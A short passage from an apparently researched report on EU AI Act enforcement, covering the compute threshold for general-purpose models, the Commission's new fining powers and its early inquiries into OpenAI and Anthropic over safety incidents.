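It is unclear whether, by December 2026, the Commission had designated a model below the threshold, ruled on a rebuttal or begun to change the number. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in April, when Bertuzzi described it as outdated. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, only since August 2. Its first known enforcement work concerns safety incidents. Euronews covered it in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.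 Those inquiries test how the Commission deals with two of the largest developers, so they provide no evidence on whether it can find a dangerous model that the threshold leaves out.
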